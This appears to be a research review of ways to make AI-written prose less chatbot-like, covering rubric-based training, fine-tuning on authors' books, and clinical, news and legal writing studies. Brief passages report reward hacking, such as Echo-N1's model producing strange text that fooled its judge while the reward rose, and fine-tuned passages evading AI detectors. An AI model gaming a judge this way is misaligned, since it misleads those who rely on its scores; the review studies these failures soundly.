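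*Writer-R1* (2026) shows that results depend heavily on the rubric. A small model scored 0.863 on a writing test with rubrics built up inductively, and 0.766 with rubrics that a model generated directly. Reinforcement learning added only about 0.05 in each case, and with the directly generated rubrics it lowered the score for academic and engineering writing from 0.78 to 0.74. The scores measure overall quality, not whether the prose sounded less like a chatbot's.

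### Rubrics learned from published prose

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), a team led by Meta researchers, derived the rubrics in *Aligning Autoresearch* from experts' published writing instead of collecting new grades.

They first showed why ordinary automatic judges would give poor training feedback. They removed a section from each of several well-written research papers and had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement. Automatic judges preferred the model's version to the author's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When the judges used ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's version won every time. Such rubrics tend to be long checklists of the paper's claims and results, so a section that squeezes in the whole paper meets more of the criteria than one whose author left things out on purpose.

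The researchers therefore looked for rubrics that would score the authors' sections above a model's. One model wrote rubrics from a general instruction, and a judge used them to score both versions of a section. Another model, Kimi K2.6, then revised the instruction to raise the author's score relative to the model's. On papers not used in the revisions, a 4.2-point lead for the model became a 2.8-point lead for the author. The new rubrics rewarded economy, careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose.

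Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B against these rubrics, with a much larger Qwen model as the judge. They did the same for continuing stories and writing Wikipedia sections. For the final test, they switched the judge to GPT-5.6 and set the human text's score at 10.

| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 |

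The researchers also compared the trained and original models' texts without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model's text in 16 of 18 comparisons on papers and 19 of 20 on stories. The comparisons on papers used the researchers' own work, so they knew the subject well. But they were testing their own method, and these comparisons didn't include the human originals.

The weak result for Wikipedia may be partly due to the judge failing to apply the rubrics well. In a separate check, Qwen3.5-27B, the weakest of four judges, still ranked model text above human text in stories and Wikipedia sections when given the improved rubrics.

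### How new habits replace old ones

The rubric scores suggest that the stories became much more like human writing. Simple counts of their surface features show a less consistent change.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Before training | After rubric training | With an added reward for surface features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
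| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Dashes per 100 words | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Overall match with human surface features | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 |

After training, the model's sentences went from too short to far too long compared with those in the human stories, and it went from using too few semicolons to too many. Its overall match with human writing fell slightly, while its rubric score almost tripled. The human stories were old enough to be out of copyright, so the judge may have scored long sentences and semicolons highly as signs of the right period or of literary quality.

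To correct this, Li and colleagues ran a small experiment with a second reward, a program that counts such features and compares the counts with those in the human author's text. This brought sentence length and semicolon use close to human levels without lowering the rubric score. But the use of question and exclamation marks hardly changed, and this method can't correct habits that the program wasn't written to count.

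A model's old habits can survive preference learning because, even in the ideal result, an answer's probability still depends partly on its probability before training. Suppose a model is 20 times as likely to write a sentence with "tapestry" as a plainer one, and the judge gives both the same score. After training, the first sentence is still 20 times as likely as the second. Training on a rubric's scores therefore doesn't change habits that don't affect the score. If the judge wrongly gives higher scores to answers with a habit, training makes that habit more common.

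A judge that scores one answer at a time can't detect when a phrase is overused across many answers. The reward that led ChatGPT to mention goblins so often, for example, favoured a metaphor that was charming at first but became tiresome with repetition.

Rewarding a model directly for writing like a person doesn't avoid the problem. *Echo-N1* (2025) rewarded its model whenever a judge took the model's text for a person's. The reward kept rising while the model produced strange text that fooled the judge, so the team decided to train its own judge.

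*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of failure to errors among the highest-scoring answers, where a reward model can't reliably distinguish excellent from very good. Training pushes the assistant towards those answers. Chakrabarty's reward model could have the same weakness, since it agreed with individual writers only 55% of the time when two scores were close. The weakness would matter more for training an assistant whose answers would soon all score highly than for choosing among 20 edits of a weak draft.

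Developers can respond by updating the rubric as the model changes. After Li and colleagues' first round of training on papers, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, higher than the human authors scored. Li and colleagues then wrote new rubrics aimed at the model's remaining faults. It scored 7.0 on these, compared with 10.4 for the untrained model. A second round of training brought it back to 10.4. Each round can remove the faults that the last one introduced, but only if the new rubrics detect them.

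### Are experts better teachers than lay raters?

Researchers could test this directly by training two copies of one base model on the same answers, one with experts' grades and the other with lay people's. A brief search found no such experiment.

In a dataset called MultiPref, 227 crowdworkers with different levels of expertise compared answers to 5,323 prompts. Each comparison has four ratings, so researchers could train separate reward models on the ratings of more and less expert workers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the dataset instead to test whether reward models improve when they account for how strong a preference is.

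There is reason to expect training on experts' judgements to have a different effect from training on other readers' judgements. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two earlier studies of creative writing in which ordinary readers rated machine-written texts above human ones, and two in which literary experts did the opposite. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing had an estimated 19% chance of choosing GPT-4o's text over a human writer's for quality when the model had only been prompted. Other college-educated readers were more favourable to the AI texts. According to *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), reward models often already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgements can still improve them.

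Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the quality of the human examples matters. With their learned rubrics, well-written papers scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's versions, average papers 0.95 higher and poorly written ones only 0.37 higher, so the method would learn little from weak writing. But these results compare better and worse authors, not expert and lay raters.

Chakrabarty's results can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of editing either, because the writers who supplied the training data were experts who edited the text, whereas ordinary raters choose between drafts. To separate the two effects, researchers would need both experts and lay people to do both tasks. Careful edits by lay people might teach a model more than experts' choices between drafts.

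## Does training on professionals' own writing change the style?

Fine-tuning a model on one author's books can remove much of the recognisable chatbot style. In the main experiment, a detector flagged as AI-written 97% of the passages that models wrote from a prompt alone, but 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Trained writers also preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to other writers' imitations of the same authors. However, the experiment covered only short literary passages, and each fine-tuned model was trained on a single author, so it doesn't show that a general assistant could write this way.

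Unaided prose, such as a novel written before chatbots existed, has one clear advantage as training data over edited chatbot drafts, which still contain some of the chatbot's habits.

### LIMA's thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how much text it takes to set a model's style. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference learning. They were testing what they called the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in base training, and that post-training mainly teaches it which format to use with users.

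People wrote nearly all the answers, but few of them were professional writers. The researchers took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from a Reddit forum for short stories. They wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing set of language tasks.

They also chose and wrote the answers to sound like an assistant. They discarded Stack Exchange answers that were short or in the first person, and often began their own answers by acknowledging the question. When asked how to help a clever six-year-old make friends, the resulting model began "That's great that your daughter is so smart!" and followed with a bulleted list. Human-written examples can therefore teach the chatbot style if developers select for it.

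Crowd workers judged LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's on 43% of 300 test prompts, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, on 65%. In tests with a smaller model, training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve the average score, but filtering the examples for quality and style raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. ChatGPT gave these scores, so they may partly reflect its biases.

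Two later papers limit the claim about abilities, though neither tested prose style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that 1,000 task-specific examples worked far better than LIMA's examples on maths and multi-step questions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to bring a model to a given score, by finding short programs that do so. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for a strong result. But base models could need megabytes or even gigabytes to reach scores that post-trained models reached with far less, so post-training does a good deal to make existing abilities usable.

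### Fifty authors, 28 writers and three models

The main evidence on professional prose comes from one experiment with two published analyses. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, uses the judgements of 28 trained writers and 516 general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), uses a smaller panel of 131 general readers and adds interviews with 21 of the writers. Both papers have the same 28 writers, 50 authors and number of passages, and report the same levels of agreement among the writers, so the second isn't an independent replication of the first.

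Five doctoral students in English literature helped the researchers choose 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood, Han Kang and Colson Whitehead. For each author, the researchers prepared 20 sample passages, a description of the style and a detailed summary of another passage. The task was to turn the summary into a passage of up to 450 words in the author's style.

Of the 28 writers, 27 had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts. They could choose which authors to imitate, had no time limit and earned $75 per passage. Three writers imitated each author, which gave 150 passages.

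In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and samples as the writers. For the fine-tuned condition, the researchers bought the ebooks of 30 living authors and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o summarised each passage, and the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's words. They left the test passage out of the training data. Each of the 30 models wrote one passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three writers' versions.

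The judges compared one human and one machine passage at a time without knowing which was which. For quality, they chose the better-written passage. For style, they also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to it. Three of the 28 writers judged each pair, but never their own work. General readers also judged each pair, with 19 or 21 readers per pair in the larger analysis and five in the smaller one.

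### What the judges preferred

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. After fine-tuning, the trained writers' odds ratio for style was 8.16 in the model's favour. That sounds like eight votes to one, but it divides the odds of choosing the model's passage by the odds of choosing the person's:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] / [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

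An odds ratio of 8.16 corresponds to a 0.74 probability that a judge chooses the model's passage, or fewer than three votes for it to every one against.

The table shows how often judges chose the model's passage. The single judgements come from the larger analysis and the majority votes from the smaller one. The single judgements for prompted models are approximate because they are calculated from the odds ratios.

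| Judges and question | Prompted, single judgements | Prompted, majority votes | Fine-tuned, single judgements | Fine-tuned, majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 28% | 74% | 81% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 17% | 58% | 62% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 47% | 80% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 56% | 70% | 69% |

Fine-tuning changed the trained writers' choices most. They clearly preferred human passages to those of prompted models, but preferred the fine-tuned models' passages to the human ones on both questions. Their preference on quality was fairly narrow, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. General readers slightly preferred the models' prose for quality even without fine-tuning.

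The prompted columns combine three models, while the fine-tuned columns cover only GPT-4o, but Chakrabarty and Dhillon also give results for GPT-4o alone. The trained writers, by majority vote, preferred it in 12% of the quality comparisons when it was prompted and in about five times as many after fine-tuning. General readers had liked GPT-4o best of the three prompted models, and its quality results with them didn't change significantly after fine-tuning. So fine-tuning made more difference to the trained writers, who had disliked the house style.

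The two groups also gave different reasons. General readers praised passages that flowed well or were easy to follow, and one complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for long sentences. The trained writers more often cited the narrator's voice, concrete images and the rhythm of particular sentences. They also agreed with one another far more, with kappas of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.08 to 0.26 for the general readers in the larger analysis.

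When the researchers pooled all the readers' judgments, the fine-tuned model won more than half of its comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors on style and for 28 on quality. The amount of training text made little difference, although Tony Tulathimutte had published only two books and the researchers had more than 20 by Haruki Murakami. At 50,000 to 80,000 words per book, two books would yield 150 to 640 training passages, so Zhou and colleagues' finding that a small training set can determine a model's manner seems to apply to literary style too. However, the researchers made only one training pass through the books by Murakami and three other authors, and three passes through the rest, which may have hidden some of the benefit of more text.

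These results don't show that a model writes better than Atwood or Murakami, or better than the 28 writers do in their own voices. The researchers left out the famous authors' own passages because judges might have recognised them. The 28 writers were mostly students and recent graduates aged 25 to 35, and the researchers acknowledge that these writers may not be especially good mimics.

The fine-tuned models' output sometimes contained grammatical errors or inconsistencies, so GPT-4o corrected these and any awkward phrasing before the judges saw it. The researchers also generated a new passage when a model left out part of the summary. The judges made 4,320 comparisons in this condition, but all of them involved the same 30 machine-written passages, and another 30 from the same models could have done somewhat better or worse.

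### Fewer clichés and fewer detections

The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from prompted models but only one of the 30 from fine-tuned models. GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted models' passages and none of the fine-tuned models'. Neither detector flagged any human passages. GPT-4o's corrections evidently didn't restore enough of the house style to trigger the detectors.

In one test passage, from Whitehead's novel *The Underground Railroad*, a speaker describes a farm where Black Americans have taken refuge. GPT-4o, with prompting alone, called the farm "a sweet lie whispered against the gales of history". The version fine-tuned on Whitehead's writing produced "Valentine Farm is a delusion."

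Whitehead's own passage opens with the same five words. The summary may have supplied most of them, or GPT-4o may have seen the novel in its base training. The researchers checked for copying and found that, overall, the models' passages shared little wording with the originals. But Liu and Mireshghallah (2026) found in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that fine-tuning on an author's books can lead models to reproduce long stretches of copyrighted text, so low overlap in 30 short passages doesn't mean such models never copy.

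The trained writers tended to reject the prompted passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be machine-written. Fine-tuning greatly weakened this link. To test whether clichés explained the link, the researchers had Claude list possible clichés in each passage and kept those that two of the researchers independently confirmed. Clichés accounted for 16.4% of the link in the prompted passages and 1.3% in the fine-tuned ones.

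The researchers conclude that fine-tuning won readers over by removing quirks such as clichés. The detector results make this plausible, but clichés explain only about a sixth of the original link. The drop to 1.3% adds little support, because Pangram flagged so few fine-tuned passages that there was little link left to explain.

### Why fine-tuning does more than a prompt

A prompt gives the model more text to take into account but doesn't change its parameters. The habits that post-training made probable are still probable, even with 20 passages of Whitehead in the prompt. The same was true when Anand and colleagues gave models human openings to continue. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) found a similar limit with everyday writers. Examples in the prompt brought a model closer to a writer's style, but a gap remained, especially in informal writing.

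Fine-tuning changes the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, describe the correction at each position in the author's text as the difference between what the author wrote and what the model expected:

correction(token) = (1 if the author wrote this token, otherwise 0) − p_old(token)

p_new(token) ∝ p_old(token) × exp(η × correction(token))

In these formulas, p_old and p_new are the token's probabilities before and after one training step, and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a model finishing the sentence "The silence was..." gives "palpable" a probability of 0.9 and "complete" 0.1. The author wrote "complete", so the correction is +0.9 for "complete" and −0.9 for "palpable". With an η of 1, one step raises the probability of "complete" from 10% to 40%. In practice, training makes much smaller changes at many positions. It does this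 by adjusting the model's parameters, so a correction in one sentence also affects similar sentences.

Training against a rubric leaves in place habits that don't affect the score. Fine-tuning on professionals' writing can remove them because it compares the model's predictions with the author's text at every token. Each time the model gives "palpable" a high probability and the author wrote something else, training makes "palpable" less likely, even if nobody has listed the word as a fault. The same applies to "-ing" clauses and other habits that editors tend to overlook.

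Zhang and colleagues also compared the two approaches on headlines, research paper titles and tweets. Fine-tuning on a person's earlier writing did better on average than putting five examples in the prompt. For paper titles, one model scored 0.461 after fine-tuning and 0.372 with examples, on a scale where 1 means the generated title uses the same words as the real one. The advantage isn't limited to fiction, but these texts are very short, and sharing words with a real title is only a rough sign of having the same style.

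It is unclear how much of the improvement depends on the particular author. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon compared the model trained on each author's books with a prompted model and with human writers, but not with a model trained on another author's books. Training on any well-written books might have removed most of the house style, and the author's own books might have been needed only for the finer points of voice. If so, a developer could improve an assistant's prose without making it sound like any particular author. Researchers could test this by having a model trained on Atwood's books write the Murakami passages and asking judges about quality and style separately.

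### Short passages, one author at a time

A 450-word passage can show a voice, but not whether a model can sustain it or build a plot. The models also worked from summaries of what should happen, so they didn't have to invent the story. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to write whole stories in the style of Mark Twain, Jane Austen, Charles Dickens or Thomas Hardy. The main reward comes from a program that scores how closely the style matches, and the researchers added smaller rewards for content and completeness to keep long stories stable. The style score doesn't measure whether readers would still enjoy the imitation after 20 pages.

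Training a separate model for each author suits a ghostwriting tool better than an assistant. A single model trained on all 30 might learn to switch between them on request, since the training prompts named the author, but it might also blend them into a new average style. The 50 authors wrote mainly fiction, memoir and essays, while most requests to an assistant don't call for a novelist's voice, which could be a nuisance in a set of instructions. Workplace documents present other difficulties, such as confidentiality and fixed formats.

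The researchers didn't test whether the fine-tuned models could still do an assistant's other work. Zhang and colleagues warn that training on a narrow set of personal texts can make a model lose general abilities, which is known as catastrophic forgetting. The grammatical slips and inconsistencies that GPT-4o had to correct suggest that the training made the models worse in some ways even at fiction. A writer who uses the model only for stories might not mind losing its general abilities, but a company could hardly release an assistant that had become worse at following instructions.

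The order of training also matters. In this experiment, the author's books came last, after all of GPT-4o's post-training. A developer who used professional prose earlier, in supervised fine-tuning, would probably follow it with preference learning, and raters' tastes could then bring the house style back. Suppose a model has learned to write an author's plain version of a sentence 90% of the time and a more polished, chatbot-like version 10%, and raters prefer the polished version in 55% of comparisons. Under the formula for ideal preference learning, a beta of 0.1 would raise the polished version's share from 10% to 45%, and a beta of 0.05 would raise it to 86%.

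Nobody seems to have tried this with an author's style. The closest study is *Narrative Flattening* (2026), in which an Olmo model continued 3,500 stories at each stage of its training. It reports that post-training reduces variation in theme, emotion and style. But the model had ordinary post-training throughout, so the study can't show how well an author's voice would survive the later stages. That would also depend on the raters. The general readers in the literary experiment liked the fine-tuned passages, so raters with similar tastes might weaken the author's voice less than the example assumes.

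The prompted models in the experiment date from 2024. Newer ones may imitate authors better from a prompt alone, so the gap between prompting and fine-tuning could be smaller now.

### Cost, consent and copyright

Fine-tuning a model on an author's work and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The researchers estimate that one of their writers would earn $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. This comparison understates the cost of using the model, because the $81 covers only raw text, and somebody would still have to plan the book, join the passages and edit the result.

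In interviews, many of the writers were dismayed to learn that they had preferred a machine's work, and one called it "deeply distressing". Several feared that new authors would have to compete with cheap imitations, and some called for stronger copyright protection and for publishers to disclose AI use. American copyright law protects an author's wording but not a style, so the legal dispute is mainly about copying books to train models. American courts had not settled it by 5 November 2026, according to Williams (2026) in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. In June 2025 one federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but its building of a pirate library was not, according to Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). That same month another judge ruled for Meta in a case where the authors had offered no evidence of harm to their market, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey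 v. Meta* (2026). The judge still accepted that large numbers of machine-written books could dilute that market, a concern the US Copyright Office shares. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon argue that their results are evidence of this danger, and that training a model to imitate one author should not count as fair use. But their readers judged blind and bought nothing, so the experiment doesn't measure lost sales. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that on 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected fair use where a market for licensing the material exists or is emerging. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, also points to licensing markets in a brief supporting the plaintiffs in the litigation against OpenAI. In the Authors Guild's own case against OpenAI and Microsoft, both sides had filed their final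 briefs on fair use by late November, but the court had not yet held a hearing, according to the Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026).

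## Can a model learn to write like a doctor, a lawyer or a journalist?

Fine-tuning can teach a model the form and wording of a narrow kind of professional document. In the most direct medical test, four physicians couldn't tell a fine-tuned model's discharge notes from those written by hospital doctors. But training on clinicians' text can teach a model to add details it has no evidence for. There is hardly any published evidence on whether fine-tuning on professionals' writing changes a model's style in law or journalism.

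### What professional style consists of

A novelist's style is personal, while a profession's style is mostly shared. Colleagues expect certain information in certain places and know the same terms, so they can leave a good deal unsaid. The two texts below are invented, and both record the same visit. This is how a chatbot might write it up:

> The patient is a 52-year-old woman who has had numbness and tingling in her right hand for six weeks. Her symptoms are worse at night and often disrupt her sleep. She has no weakness in the hand and no neck pain. Bending her right wrist brought on the tingling, which indicates carpal tunnel syndrome, a common condition caused by pressure on a nerve in the wrist. She will wear a splint at night to relieve the pressure. If her symptoms have not improved in six weeks, she will have nerve conduction studies to help confirm the diagnosis.

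And this is how a clinician might:

> HPI: 52F, 6 wk numbness/tingling R hand, worse at night, wakes her. Denies weakness, neck pain.
>
> Exam: Phalen + on R.
>
> A/P: Likely carpal tunnel syndrome. Night splint. NCS if no better in 6 wk.

The note is about a third as long and has a fixed form. HPI (history of present illness) is what the patient reports, and A/P is the assessment and plan, so a colleague who only needs the plan can go straight to the last line. Clinicians know that "52F" means a 52-year-old woman, "Phalen +" means that bending the wrist brought on the symptoms, and "NCS" means nerve conduction studies.

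The note doesn't explain carpal tunnel syndrome or the purpose of the splint, because the reader knows both. But it keeps the symptoms the patient doesn't have (clinicians call these pertinent negatives), because their absence counts against other diagnoses. It also describes the diagnosis as "likely", while the chatbot's "indicating" makes it sound settled.

### How clinicians edit a model's notes

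Many American clinicians now use ambient AI tools, which record a visit and draft a note from it. The clinician edits the draft before signing it, and these edits show where it departs from clinical style. Most of the detailed studies come from the University of California, Irvine's health system.

Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Twenty-six said they edited drafts to make them more professional or quicker to review, and 17 said they did so to protect the accuracy of the record. One found the drafts "too wordy and paragraphy". Another wanted the medical term "melena" where the draft had "black stool". Several complained that the tool turned a possible diagnosis into a definite one. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", partly as legal protection.

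Style plays a smaller role in counts of actual edits. Guo, Hu and colleagues sorted 713 edits from 200 notes in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), and an edit could fall into several categories. Of these edits, 40.0% changed tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% changed symptoms, 11.6% changed terminology and 7.2% changed language style. However, "language style" covered only hedging and politeness. No category covered shortening or rearranging a note, although the researchers list these among the main kinds of change they saw, so the figures probably understate how much clinicians edit for style.

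Clinicians seem to edit AI draft notes mostly by cutting. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 note sections before and after editing. Lay terms such as "high blood pressure" fell by 28%, and clinical terms fell by 29%. Clinicians replaced only about 1% of the deleted lay terms with the matching clinical term.

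When clinicians reworded passages in AI-drafted notes, they used hedges such as "likely" and "may" only slightly more often than the AI had. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, counted 6,990 hedges in these passages before the edits and 10,381 after. But the passages also grew by more than 40%, so the rate rose only from about 29 to 30 hedges per 1,000 words. The particular words that clinicians swapped are better evidence that they prefer caution. The most frequent change was from "likely" to "possibly", though it occurred only 71 times.

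### Training on discharge notes

In *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes*, Burn, Zwick and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B, an open model, on doctors' finished German-language notes at a Swiss hospital. They trained a separate copy for each of three kinds of admission, using 1,028 notes for planned chemotherapy, 1,920 for acute coronary syndrome and 1,494 for acute lower back pain.

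Nine physicians then rated notes on 30 patients without knowing which model or method had produced each note. They scored each note from 1 to 5 on nine qualities, including organisation, succinctness, accuracy and freedom from invented facts, so the total could range from 9 to 45.

| Model and method | Median score |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B, instructions only | 28 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, four example notes in the prompt | 32 |
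| Mixtral 8×22B, four example notes in the prompt | 30 |
| Mixtral 8×7B, fine-tuned | 33 |

The fine-tuned model's advantage was clearest in structure, comprehensibility and how natural the tone seemed, so this is one of the few studies that partly separate style from accuracy. But the fine-tuned model's median score was only one point higher than that of the same model with four examples in the prompt, and agreement among the physicians was poor, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

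In a second test, four other physicians each read 60 notes, half by doctors and half by the fine-tuned model, and guessed which were which. They were right 51.7% of the time. They labelled 35% of the model's notes as machine-written, and 32% of the doctors'. The test had no notes from the model before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much of the resemblance came from fine-tuning. The physicians also didn't have the patients' records, so a note could pass as a doctor's and still be wrong.

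### When clinicians know more than the model

In the literary experiments, the model received a summary of what each passage should contain. Clinicians' notes are harder to learn from because they often include information missing from the model's input, such as a later test result or something said in the corridor. A model trained on such notes can therefore learn to write a plausible test result whether or not one exists.

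*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 45% of the edited notes from one commercial tool contain at least one addition that the model's input doesn't support. Real edits of this kind aren't public, so the researchers simulated them. Three small models drafted summaries of 5,821 hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited each draft to match first the content and then the style of the clinician's own summary. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on its edited drafts.

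| Model | Match with clinicians' medical terms, before → after | Accuracy rating (1–5), before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

All three models' writing became more like what clinicians write but less faithful to the records. Training on the clinicians' own summaries gave similar results, so writing from scratch doesn't solve the problem. Some of the "unsupported" content may have been correct, because the public database lacks some records the clinicians had.

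The remedy was to undo the unsupported edits before training, which kept much of the improvement and largely preserved accuracy. Nurse practitioners compared summaries of ten hospital stays and judged the original model better grounded in the records than the model trained on raw edits in eight of them. Once the unsupported edits were undone, they judged the trained model at least as well grounded as the original in nine. Nobody rated the style of the summaries, so the study shows how to avoid one harm of training on expert edits but gives little evidence on whether the prose sounded more like a clinician's.

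Shorter notes can leave out important information. In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025), a small model trained on drafts and clinicians' edited versions shortened patient histories by 17%, but some of what it removed was pertinent negatives, the absent symptoms that matter to a diagnosis.

### Radiology and the trouble with word counts

*Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (Li, Renner and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to teach style directly. The researchers had a language model compare pairs of radiologists' reports and list their shared habits, such as concise wording and a predictable order. They put the resulting rules into the instructions for MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, and fine-tuned it on 25,245 chest X-rays with their reports.

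BLEU-4, which measures how many four-word sequences a text shares with a reference, rose from 0.006 to 0.308 on 2,000 new X-rays. Much of this gain came from layout, because the original model didn't use the five section headings in the reference reports. The study didn't test fine-tuning without the rules, so how much the rules contributed is unknown. It also didn't measure accuracy or have radiologists judge the reports.

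*Decoding Clinician Authorial Style* (Zhao, Alili and colleagues, 2026) shows why similarity scores are a poor measure of style. Ten clinicians summarised the same 30 patients, to keep the content the same across writers. Most standard similarity measures rated two clinicians' summaries of one patient as more alike than one clinician's summaries of two patients, so the scores mainly reflected the patient's condition.

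Zhao's team then gave 20 of a clinician's summaries to GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of that person's style. The clinicians compared the models' new summaries with their own old ones, without knowing which was which. They preferred their own summaries to GPT-4's by 57 to 24, but they preferred Gemini's to their own by 43 to 35, with 12 ties. Gemini's narrow lead could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a strong model may not need fine-tuning to write an acceptable summary, although clinicians may have preferred some versions for their content rather than their style.

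### News in BBC style

The BBC has tried a similar idea in its newsroom. In March 2025 a BBC interviewee told the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) that the corporation was developing its own language model to reflect its style and standards. In June it announced a public pilot of Style Assist (NewscastStudio, *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools*, 2025). A BBC-trained model rewrites stories from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, whose reporters work for local news organisations with BBC funding, and a senior journalist checks each story before publication. The first teams to try it were in Wales and the east of England.

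Rewriting a partner's story is a good setting for learning style, because the story already contains the facts and the model only has to change how they are presented. According to The Media Online (2026), rewriting a story by hand can take about 30 minutes, and the tool should cut that substantially. The BBC doesn't appear to have published how much time the pilot saved, how often journalists corrected the style, or whether the rewriting introduced errors.

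Independent research gives some reason to check for omissions. *AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) had a model rewrite articles to suit particular Danish newspapers, and found that information about sources could disappear. A story might then match the newspaper's style but lack the information readers need to judge its claims. Measuring how similar the story is to a journalist's version isn't enough to catch such omissions. *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows* (2025), which covers more than 6,000 news articles, found that similarity to human-written articles was not a reliable sign of quality.

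### Legal documents

Lawyers have compared models with their colleagues several times, but mostly on substance. In 2025, LegalBenchmarks.ai gave 13 AI tools and a group of lawyers 30 contract-drafting tasks. Legaltech Monitor's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that the best tool produced a reliable draft 73.3% of the time and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one contract if both did all 30 tasks. The study rated reliability and usefulness but not style, according to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers* (2025).

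The law firm Ashurst came closer to testing style when it asked an expert panel to judge case summaries blind. Legal Futures' *GenAI helps lawyers overcome 'blank page syndrome'* reports that the panel recognised all the lawyers' summaries as human but mistook half of the AI summaries for human work. The lawyers scored higher on accuracy, so the panel may have been judging by content as well as wording.

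Stanford's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026) reports that law professors preferred AI answers to their peers' answers 75% of the time. The questions came from students, so a clear and patient explanation was the right style. The result doesn't show that a model can write a contract or a court filing as a practising lawyer would.

A Polish study gives the clearest example of models writing in a good legal style but getting the substance wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), researchers gave models the qualifying exam for the country's National Board of Appeal, which includes writing a judgment. The examiners praised the models' style and language, but none of the judgments was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions. The researchers warn that such text can mislead non-experts into thinking it is legally correct.

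These comparisons test existing tools and models. None tests a model before and after training on lawyers' documents, so they can't show whether such training would change the style.

### Simplified Technical English

Aircraft manuals have unusually strict rules. Simplified Technical English is a controlled form of the language that the aerospace industry developed for maintenance documents, since many of the people who use them aren't native speakers. Nieminen (2025), in *Expert in the Loop*, a master's thesis at the University of Gothenburg, lists some of its rules:

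| Rule | Not allowed | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Use a word only as its approved part of speech | Dim the lights. | Set the lights to the dim position. |
| Avoid complex verb forms | The temperature must be adjusted. | Adjust the temperature. |
| Choose the simpler approved verb | Implement the procedure. | Do the procedure. |

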